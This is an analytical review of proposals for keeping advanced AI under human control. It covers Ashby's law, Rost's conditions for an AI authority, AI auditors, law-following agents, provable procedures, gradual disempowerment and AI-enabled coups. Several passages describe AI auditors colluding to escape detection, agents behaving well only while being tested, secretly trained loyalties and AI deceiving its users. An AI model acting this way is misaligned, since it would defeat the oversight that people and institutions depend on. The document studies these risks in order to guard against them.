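A regulator also needs information. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In another of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him news for eight hours a day, at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's variety. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so even complete intelligence about the enemy would not be enough, however brilliant he is. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents: any disturbance beyond the channel's capacity shows up in the outcome.

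*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits. An audit happens once, while a fleet of AI agents produces new behaviour continuously, so an audit cannot be the only form of oversight. The paper does not present this as a proof.

The source of a regulator's information also matters. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has changed. Ashby showed that a regulator who sees only outcomes can never be perfect, because the better she holds the outcome steady, the less she learns about the disturbances. She can still do well if small errors warn her of large ones. Incident reporting relies on such warnings, so it fails when the first error is a catastrophe. To do better, she has to observe the disturbance itself, which for AI means inspecting systems before they cause harm.

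An overseer may not need to see everything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested an AI judge and varied how many of an instruction's constraints it could see. The score for the feedback loop rose from −0.120 when the judge saw none of them to +0.042 when it saw 63 per cent, but only to +0.048 when it saw them all.

### Rost's six conditions

Counts of responses and bits don't measure whether the overseer understands what she sees. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed such understanding. In these theories, citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, tell when power is arbitrary and judge an authority by its record. This assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, a condition Rost calls cognitive comparability.

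To test the assumption, Rost imagines giving a superintelligent AI system a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI authority, and they have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes the system at least tries to do its job. Failing any one of six conditions is enough to reject the arrangement.

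| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | The authority's work is visible, it must justify itself, and others can impose sanctions | Fails at present, but technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
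| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it has no unchecked power over them | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design could help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, but better design could help |

Rost counts four of these failures (legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience) as structural, meaning they would occur however people built the arrangement and would get worse as the gap widened.

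He first applies the conditions to existing institutions, where the gap is modest. Central banks do fairly well on accountability. They publish minutes, their heads testify to legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. Even if a bank is unclear about its reasoning, it has to answer questions from a committee whose economists can tell whether inflation is on target.

The Roman dictatorship is his example of corrigibility. In an emergency the Romans gave one man full authority for at most six months, and only to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The system worked while the dictator was not much stronger than everyone else and lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and last.

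In the European Union, member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all contest what the European Commission does, though critics say there is still too little real political opposition. National parliaments can also issue a "yellow card" if they think the subject of a proposal should be left to individual countries. If objections worth a third of their votes arrive within eight weeks, the Commission has to review the proposal but may keep it. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a planned regulation on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the plan but said it had done so because member governments didn't support it, so the formal check apparently worked because political conditions happened to favour it.

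On legitimacy, Rost uses the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing, provided they were warned about its limitations. Outsiders could not inspect the program because its developer claimed it as a trade secret, but people could have understood it. Rost calls this opacity, which better tools or disclosure can fix. He reserves "incomprehensibility" for reasoning that people could not follow even with full access, and he expects it from a superintelligence because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot.

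People might instead judge the AI authority by its results, as they judge central banks. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy. But somebody has to choose the measures of success and notice when they stop reflecting what people care about. A system that understands the measures better than its overseers do could also influence those measures.

His argument about non-domination draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to replace officials or narrow their powers, but neither works if the power comes from the capability gap. People would have the legal right to decide (formal control) without the power to change what happens (effective control). OpenAI's board was in this position when it dismissed Sam Altman.

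The two design problems, the growth of an AI authority's powers and reliance on a single system, are more familiar. Legislatures might hand the authority one subject after another because it performs well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, or it might gain powers because the mandate's boundaries are vague. Rost suggests a rigid constitution, emergency rules agreed beforehand and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. Relying on one system creates a single point of failure, and using several could reduce that risk.

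### Why the checks would fail together

Rost's most useful finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the authority does. At present an institution can do badly on one of these conditions and well on another, so each acts as a separate check. If the overseers lose the ability to evaluate the authority, they lose all three checks at once.

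Adding oversight bodies does little to catch abuses that none of them can understand. Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss one abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases. Now suppose that one abuse in a hundred is too complex for any of them to understand, so all three are certain to miss it. The failure rate rises to about 11 in a thousand. A fourth such body would have cut the original rate tenfold, but it cuts the new rate only to about 10 in a thousand. If half of all abuses were too complex for these bodies to understand, about half would go undetected, however many bodies the government set up.

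Rost labels accountability a failure that technical progress might solve, which fits poorly with his claim that it is one of the checks that fail together because of the gap. He concedes that the label may understate the problem.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and contains no measurements. Rost, its only author, directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. The paper considers a single AI authority, although Rost says that several with different goals might check each other. It also assumes that the system tries to do its job, which leaves out the more dangerous case of a system that doesn't.

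One objection is that the result is circular. Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand their rulers, and applies them to a ruler he defines as beyond understanding. He replies that the conditions are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the conditions distinguish between institutions, but his verdict on this ruler's legitimacy still follows almost directly from how he defines it. The argument about linked checks is stronger, since it applies to any system that becomes too capable for its overseers' tools.

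Rost may also be too quick to assume that people cannot judge what they could not have produced. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes less time than solving it. He allows for this when he suggests restricting an AI authority to areas where people can assess the results. That would include checking whether a bridge design meets its load limits, but not judging a hundred-year treaty, whose effects would become visible far too late.

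### AI systems that check one another

If human overseers can't keep up, they could use AI systems to help them. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people and AI agents to work together in changing combinations, rather than a singularity in the form of one gigantic mind. They want institutions for these groups modelled on courts, markets and bureaucracies. Governments would have their own AI systems, with openly chosen values such as fairness and due process. Without such systems, they write, a financial regulator would have to fight collusion between AI trading platforms with business graduates and spreadsheets. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine risk assessments made by the executive branch's AI.

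Their main evidence comes from inside individual models. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that this made the models more accurate on hard problems. That is far from showing that separate AI systems would expose each other's misconduct.

For that to work, the auditing system has to be roughly as capable as the one it audits. If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, an auditing system that a government bought a year ago can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest system can. Auditing systems also need different weaknesses from one another. If several agencies buy theirs from the same developer, or from developers who train on much the same data, the systems may share a blind spot, as in the example of the court, auditor and committee. The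 systems also must not collude, and people would find collusion hard to detect if they relied on the same systems to look for it.

People would still have to settle disagreements between AI systems. This is easier than evaluating every decision, because people can focus on the disputed points and each side has a reason to produce evidence humans can check. Juries do something similar when expert witnesses disagree. But if the systems agree on something false, people get no warning. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain "in the loop", but don't explain how people would judge a dispute they could not follow.

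*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth force in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and divides power among the four. A system counts as an actor, whether or not it is conscious, if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. People can check AI by refusing to use it, states by banning it or requiring kill switches, and companies by limiting the capabilities they build. The paper's proposals include letting communities veto AI systems locally, having authority given to AI expire unless somebody renews it, and closing certain decisions, such as criminal sentences, to AI. The state would also own AI infrastructure so that it does not depend on the companies it regulates.

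One encouraging case in the paper is the British government's use of an algorithm to assign A-level grades in 2020, after it cancelled the exams. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after an outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. Most of the protesters could not have analysed the algorithm, but they could see the grades, and teachers' assessments were available as a replacement. A system that nobody could "easily bypass" would be much harder to reverse, so the paper's checks work best before an AI system becomes an actor by the paper's definition. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy with courts, competing firms and a state that accepts limits on its power.

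### AI agents that obey the law

People could build a limit into AI agents instead of watching each decision the agents make. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier writers mostly imagined translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. Legislators would impose duties directly on AI agents, somewhat as they already do on companies.

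The idea would preserve an old safeguard. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs other people to help, and some of them may refuse. Agents that followed every order would remove that obstacle. The idea also fits Ashby's law, because one statute could change the behaviour of millions of agents in many different situations. Legislators would not have to foresee each disturbance.

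It relies on developers being able to make agents obey the law even when nobody is watching, which is part of the unsolved alignment problem. A test for lawfulness would also face the capability gap, since an agent that understood the test might behave well only while taking it. Law is also often ambiguous, and if the agents' interpretations prevail in practice, much of the judges' power passes to the agents. Courts would have to stay independent and be able to correct those interpretations quickly.

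Requiring AI systems to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controlled the legislature could legalize his orders before giving them. A very capable agent might also find many harmful actions that nobody had thought to forbid, and people can lose influence through automation that breaks no rule.

### Procedures that people can read

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, wants advanced AI to produce "solutions, not actions", designing procedures without running anything itself. An AI system would write a procedure with fixed rules, such as a program for managing a power grid or a checklist for hospital staff. People would test it and decide through their normal political institutions whether to adopt it. Ordinary computers, or staff following the steps exactly, would then carry it out.

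To make the procedures easier to inspect, he requires the AI to write code in separate modules and explain what each module does and how it serves the whole. Engineers would test the modules individually and together, mathematically prove the most critical parts correct where they can, and keep monitoring the program while it is in use. Monitoring is necessary because even simple programs with fixed rules can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them.

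Rivelli responds to the objection that an AI system that makes mistakes will write faulty code by relying on repeated testing and human review. He cannot rule out that the system might also deceive its users, but thinks the risk is lower if it only designs procedures and learns mainly from science and engineering texts, with little about manipulation and power. He also addresses the worry that government by procedure would be oppressive, arguing that it should cover only critical systems and leave the rest of life alone.

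The most serious objection is that fixed rules may be too rigid for problems such as climate change or the world economy. Rivelli admits that some procedures might become too complicated for anyone to understand, and that governments might return to less predictable AI methods because nothing else worked. He would accept worse performance on the hardest problems in exchange for safety.

He places too much weight on the contrast between language models, which choose their words partly at random, and programs that always do the same thing. A developer can remove the randomness from a language model, and people still won't understand why it gives the answers it does. Inspection is the valuable part of his plan, but it is slow. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines of code an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about three working years, to read a program of a million lines. A team could share the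 work, but each member would then understand only part of the program. Fixed procedures also go out of date, and each revision would need another review, which would lengthen the correction delay just when technology is changing fastest.

Reading a program's code may not be enough to show that it is safe. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, describes how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. The compiler could insert the back door into other programs, and into new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in the code a reviewer would read. People who let an AI system write their procedures would therefore need tools that the same system had not written.

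### What computability theory rules out

Mathematical proof could do better than reading, but it has a limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses his result to argue that no general method can decide whether a program will harm people.

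Suppose somebody had a checker that always gave the right answer. Take any program T, with any input, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates T on that input, which is harmless in itself.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops. A method of checking whether the new program is harmful would therefore also determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist. Since a superintelligence could in principle run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment by calculating in advance whether it will do harm. By similar reasoning, no general method can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

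The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could work through them all, but this is infeasible in practice because even a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

The words "for every program" are a more important limit. A checker can be allowed to answer "don't know", and people can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. They would reject some harmless programs, but no harmful one would get through if the checker worked correctly. The Linux operating system already treats one kind of small program this way. Before Linux runs such a program in its core, a verifier must establish that the program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to use. If the verifier can't, Linux rejects the program.

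Programmers can also write a program with its proof in mind. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly twenty person-years and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. Rivelli therefore expects that, for now, engineers will prove the correctness of only the most critical parts of AI-written programs.

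AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, and this is one of the few cases in which a capability gap does little harm. Finding a proof may take a superhuman mathematician, but a small, fixed program can check each step. People who trust that program do not have to trust or understand the AI system that found the proof.

People who rely on a proof have to understand what it proves. Engineers can state precisely that a controller must never send more than a certain current through a power line, but nobody has stated precisely what it means to harm no one. Even with a perfect proof about the power line, people still have to choose the right limit. Today's leading AI models are also hard to prove things about, because training sets their billions of numbers and nobody writes them with a proof in mind. Proof is therefore better suited to the procedures that AI systems write than to the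 systems themselves.

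## Can people lose control although no rule is broken?

Even if every AI system obeyed the law and passed every inspection, people could still lose control of the institutions that use AI. Imagine a city council that has the sole legal right to adopt the city's budget. It has let its thirty analysts go because an AI system drafts better budgets than they did. A few years later, the councillors dislike a draft. They can vote it down, but nobody in the city can write another without the same system. They adopt the draft because the schools will close in January without a budget.

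The council kept formal control of the budget but lost most of its effective control. A constitutional clause reserving the budget to the council would not have helped, because the council still adopts a budget every year. The city would have had to protect the council's practical ability to refuse a budget, for example by keeping some of the analysts or by letting last year's budget continue until the council agreed on a new one.

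### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same could happen to whole societies. In their account, economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good deal of what they want, partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to function without human work and thought. The researchers think the second influence may be greater, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

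People influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and some may refuse. Ideas depend on people too, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This dependence did not prevent genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but it limited the harm somewhat.

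Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI might eventually do nearly all of that work too. Competition would then favour companies and states that relied less on people. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, but one insists on human decisions and grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent. After twenty years the second economy is about 3.7 times as large as the first. The second country's citizens could lose influence even if their government never wanted that, and the first country's government would be under great pressure to copy the second.

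Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to repair another can merely move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Harmful influence can also spread between systems. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and a company that profits from replacing workers could do the same.

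According to this argument, people could lose control even if no AI system disobeys and no official plots. But AI would have to replace people almost everywhere, including in the jobs that give them a chance to refuse. If people remained essential in even a few important roles, they would keep some leverage.

### Wages, votes and ownership

Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *Liberalism Forever*. They defend markets under democratic government as the best system even for the far future, and think that Kulveit and colleagues neglect the forces that have kept such societies stable in the past.

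Human work may keep its value even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1,000 when AI uses it to design drugs, and AI needs one minute of computing to do an accountant's hour of work. Using AI for the accounts then costs about $17 in lost drug research, so a company gains by hiring a human accountant for less than $17 an hour. If AI became ten times as valuable in drug design, that limit would rise to about $167. If computing became so plentiful that an extra hour earned only $10, the limit would fall to 17 cents. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could go either way, and that they would fall if AI and people competed for scarce resources that people need to live.

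If wages collapsed, most voters would lose income at once, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to demand redistribution. With enough redistribution, people would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would still produce what people wanted.

Goldstein and Salib also explain why a leader would keep serving people whose work she didn't need. They use selectorate theory, in which a leader spends money to keep the supporters she needs to stay in power. Suppose she has $1 billion. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she can give each of them $1 million. If she needs 10 million voters, she can give each only $100, and she would do better to spend the money on a clean water supply worth $300 to each of them. This reasoning also holds if all the money comes from taxing machines.

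Goldstein and Salib's argument about ownership is less convincing. They say that a government funded by taxes on AI would still depend on its citizens, because citizens would own the AI systems and could refuse to pay or threaten to shut them down. But a government can seize a data centre and keep it running, which it can't do with the skill of a surgeon on strike. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that voters could easily expropriate a single company that owned all the AI. Owners have also lost power before. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which gave way to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong initial position.

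That leaves the vote as people's main protection. Selectorate theory takes the number of supporters a leader needs as given. In a democracy that number is large because soldiers, police and officials would not normally help a leader ignore an election. If AI could do their jobs, she might need far fewer supporters, and the theory would predict that she would look after only those few.

### What resource-rich states can show

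The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source like oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to anyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the economist Hazem Beblawi's account of rentier states. Goldstein and Salib object that Beblawi counted only states whose income came mostly from abroad, so taxes on a domestic AI industry, however large, would not create a rentier state. They read the definition correctly. But a country without foreign income needs a productive economy at home, which until now has depended on people's work. If AI did that work, a government could have a productive economy without needing workers. A country that sold AI services to the rest of the world would also earn much of its income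 abroad.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Some oil states may therefore be autocratic for reasons that predate their oil.

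Goldstein and Salib offer Norway as a counterexample because it has a large oil income and a very responsive government. Norway had been a democracy for more than half a century when it found oil in 1969. Botswana has also held regular elections since independence in 1966 while relying heavily on diamonds. These cases suggest that a democracy with sound institutions can survive a large income that takes few workers to produce.

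Research on oil states can't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone. Norway still taxes wages outside the oil industry and relies on people to work as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. Even the most repressive oil monarchy needs human police, although it may recruit some of them abroad. The research therefore tests what happens when a government depends less on its citizens for revenue, but not what happens when it can also do without their labour, obedience and willingness to fight.

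### Can lost capacity be rebuilt?

The city council could have hired new analysts once it regretted losing the old ones. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions may reach a point where rebuilding lost expertise costs more than they will ever pay. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention drive officials from one visible crisis to the next. Experts move from prevention to emergency work, and officials hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive.

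Sahoo describes the decline with an equation. Let C be an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends, and D the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. Then

C next year = C · (1 − δ·D − α·U)

U is 1 if people don't use their capacity and 0 if they do. The constant δ is the yearly loss from complete delegation, set at 8 per cent, and α is the yearly loss from disuse, set at 9 per cent. Together they shrink capacity by 17 per cent a year, which halves it in less than four years. Lower capacity leads to more delegation, which lowers capacity further.

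In Sahoo's central case, capacity falls below the threshold for recovery after 15 to 20 years. With other values of δ and α, this takes from 8 to 50 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions, together with rules that reserve some attention for important problems, delay the fall to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38 years. Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artefact of the chosen values, because it appears with all of them.

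It does, however, follow from the equation. The quantity in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. The model includes no hiring or training, so any lasting delegation, however slight, drives capacity towards zero. Sahoo assumes, rather than derives from the equation, a threshold below which recovery is infeasible. The paper reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which this equation does not allow.

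Whether a threshold exists depends on how an institution rebuilds its capacity. Suppose first that it restores 5 per cent of its full capacity every year by recruiting from outside. If it loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, it settles at 0.05/0.17, or about 29 per cent of full capacity. It returns to that level however far it falls, so there is no point of no return.

Now suppose that it needs experienced staff both to train recruits and to persuade politicians to pay for them. Rebuilding might then be proportional to C², and slow down as the institution fills its posts. If the yearly gain is C²·(1 − C), gains and losses balance when

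C·(1 − C) = 0.17

which gives C = 0.22 and C = 0.78. An institution with more than 22 per cent of its full capacity climbs back towards 78 per cent, but one with less declines to nothing. These numbers are only illustrative. They suggest that an institution is in most danger if it can't recruit from outside, which could happen if many institutions let their experts go at the same time.

The evidence for Sahoo's values is weak. Sahoo cites one study of δ as support for a loss of 10 to 15 per cent a year, but the study reportedly found that people's ability to correct AI fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month. Even 10 per cent a month compounds to 72 per cent a year. As evidence that skills fade, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, is about short-term memory rather than skills and found no decay over time.

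Sahoo also tests the idea on US federal budgets, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the government spent nearly $7 trillion in 2024, and $92 billion is less than 2 per cent of that. Even a lasting cut in prevention spending would not show that delegation to AI had caused it, or that Congress couldn't reverse it.

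### Would people notice and resist?

A decline that took decades would give people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only the feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology.

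Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect to happen. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before any such system exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the approach of a technological singularity. Such a break makes a smooth decline less likely, but people wouldn't necessarily win the conflict or end up better off.

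Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that any country that held back would fall behind. This explains why resisting would be hard, but they say little about how strong the resistance might be.

Goldstein and Salib hope elections will keep people in control. Voters only have to see that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. This works well against absolute disempowerment, because people notice when they can't afford food, but less well against relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while incomes rise and services improve. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural networks are in some ways richer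 than ever, although their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

To make such a loss easier to see, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. A drop in that count is hard to interpret, since officials may stop objecting because the advice has improved or because they can no longer judge it. A practical exercise would be more informative. For instance, the city council could have asked its staff to draft part of the budget without the system every year.

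AI could also help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent individuals faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems. With a good AI adviser, an ordinary voter might understand a bill better than most legislators do now. But that understanding would be of little use without bargaining power, which she would lack if the government could ignore her vote and didn't need her work.

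### Seizing power with few helpers

The loss of control described so far does not require anyone to want other people to lose power, but a small group that did want this could take advantage of the same change. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a plot against President Gorbachev. They formally commanded overwhelming force, but some units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

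Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such cooperation. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, lists three routes:

- Plotters could take over a country's existing armed forces once AI does much of the soldiers' work.
- A private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons.
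- An elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on her power.

The first two routes would be plainly illegal, but the third might not be. A leader with a parliamentary majority could replace officials with AI systems, change the rules for appointing judges and extend emergency powers, all by lawful votes.

Secret loyalties would make any of these routes harder to detect. Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If the armed forces adopted it, their commanders might not find out until that person gave an order. The loyalty could also spread if the company used the system to build its successors.

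Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, to audit them for secret loyalties, and to secure them against tampering by insiders. Several independent bodies should have access to the most powerful systems, so that a few executives or officials can't keep them to themselves. Governments should require military AI to obey the law, and buy it from more than one developer. These safeguards would rely on machines instead of soldiers to refuse orders, so their reliability would depend on the quality of the training and the audits.

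Forethought, where Hadshar works, published *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* in 2026, and people connected with the institute lean towards different answers. Zershaaneh Qureshi writes in her introduction to an interview with Hadshar that Hadshar believes power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any other dramatic end to democracy. Existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and a group with a vast AI workforce might get around them. For example, a court could need three weeks to block an unlawful order that AI systems could carry out in an afternoon.

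Goldstein is a visiting senior scholar at the institute. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a conversation about the paper, he and Salib say their "null hypothesis" is that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is much more pessimistic. It argues that even a superintelligence that does exactly what its owners want would probably lead to a global dictatorship, because whoever controlled it could defeat any opposition, whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built it. This conclusion depends on one group getting so far ahead that nobody else's AI could stop it. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious path from a liberal democracy to such dominance. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights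 exist to prevent it. But these are formal controls, and the disagreement is about whether anyone could still enforce them.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that rulers would be safe from revolt. New technology might give ordinary citizens cheap and powerful weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. But weapons that let citizens threaten a tyrant would also let small groups threaten everyone else, and if only AI agents restrained a ruler, people would have lost control anyway.

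### The balance between state and society

A government can become tyrannical, but it can also become too weak to govern. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between these dangers. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while a state that is too weak is an "absent" one, which leaves people without effective law. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state unprecedented surveillance powers or by making private groups so capable that the state loses its authority over them.

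They trace these effects at three levels. Within an agency, AI may take over decisions that officials now make using their own judgment. The agency itself may change from a hierarchy of people into a connected technical system. Across the country, AI may change how citizens tell the government what they want and how the government responds.

More capable software doesn't automatically make a state more powerful. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. If private groups put AI to use faster than such agencies, the balance could tip towards an absent Leviathan even if the government bought the best systems available.

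*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models (2026)* plots the power of the state against the power of society, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Following Acemoglu and Robinson, it draws the corridor as narrow where both are weak and wider where both are strong. Liberty can therefore survive a more powerful state if society gains power too. If AI strengthened both equally, it could even make liberty easier to sustain.

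But the balance may be slow to recover from shocks. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction (2026)* presents a mathematical model of the corridor in which state and society can coexist, but no strong force restores their balance, so a small disturbance can cause a long deviation. If real societies behave like this, rapid technological change is especially dangerous, because the next shock could arrive before the effects of the last one had faded.

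Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes. They also favour new forms of citizen participation and technologies that protect privacy, to strengthen society as the state grows more capable.

Giving many groups access to powerful AI makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but it also makes it harder for a government to stop a group that wants to build a weapon. Keeping the most capable systems in a few secure facilities has the opposite effects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to give several independent bodies access lies between these extremes. The right number of bodies depends on which danger is greater at the time.

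## Can an institution be made to last and still be open to correction?

People who gained great power have tried to keep it, but they or their successors have eventually lost it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists the usual causes. Foreign powers intervene, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technology favours new ideas, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do. Later generations can also reinterpret an institution's founding text without changing it.

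The same causes have also ended bad institutions, so anyone who wants to protect a good institution from all of them has to work out how people would correct it if it turned out to be bad.

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions provide useful data on how long institutions last, because their drafters usually want them to last and historians can date when they end. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces 792 of them since 1789. It estimates that half end by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach age 50. The average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America.

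Their explanation starts with a leader who wants to exceed her powers. She may hold back if she expects citizens or other politicians to resist together, and they are more likely to do so when everyone can see in a written constitution what counts as a violation. If she goes ahead, she can amend the constitution or scrap it. The easier it is to amend, the more likely she is to do that, and the constitution survives.

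The data fit this account. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, while one that was one standard deviation harder to amend had a 13 per cent chance. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly chance of failure would be about 0.7 per cent and 4 per cent. If rapid technological change then brought ten times as many shocks, so that a decade did the damage of a century, the flexible constitution would have about a 49 per cent chance of surviving the decade, and the rigid one less than 2 per cent. This is only an illustration, but Elkins and colleagues also expect rigid constitutions to do worse when technology changes quickly.

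Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could review laws under them and, in democracies only, if the public had ratified them. Longer constitutions were slightly more durable, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), names flexibility, specificity and inclusion as the features that help.

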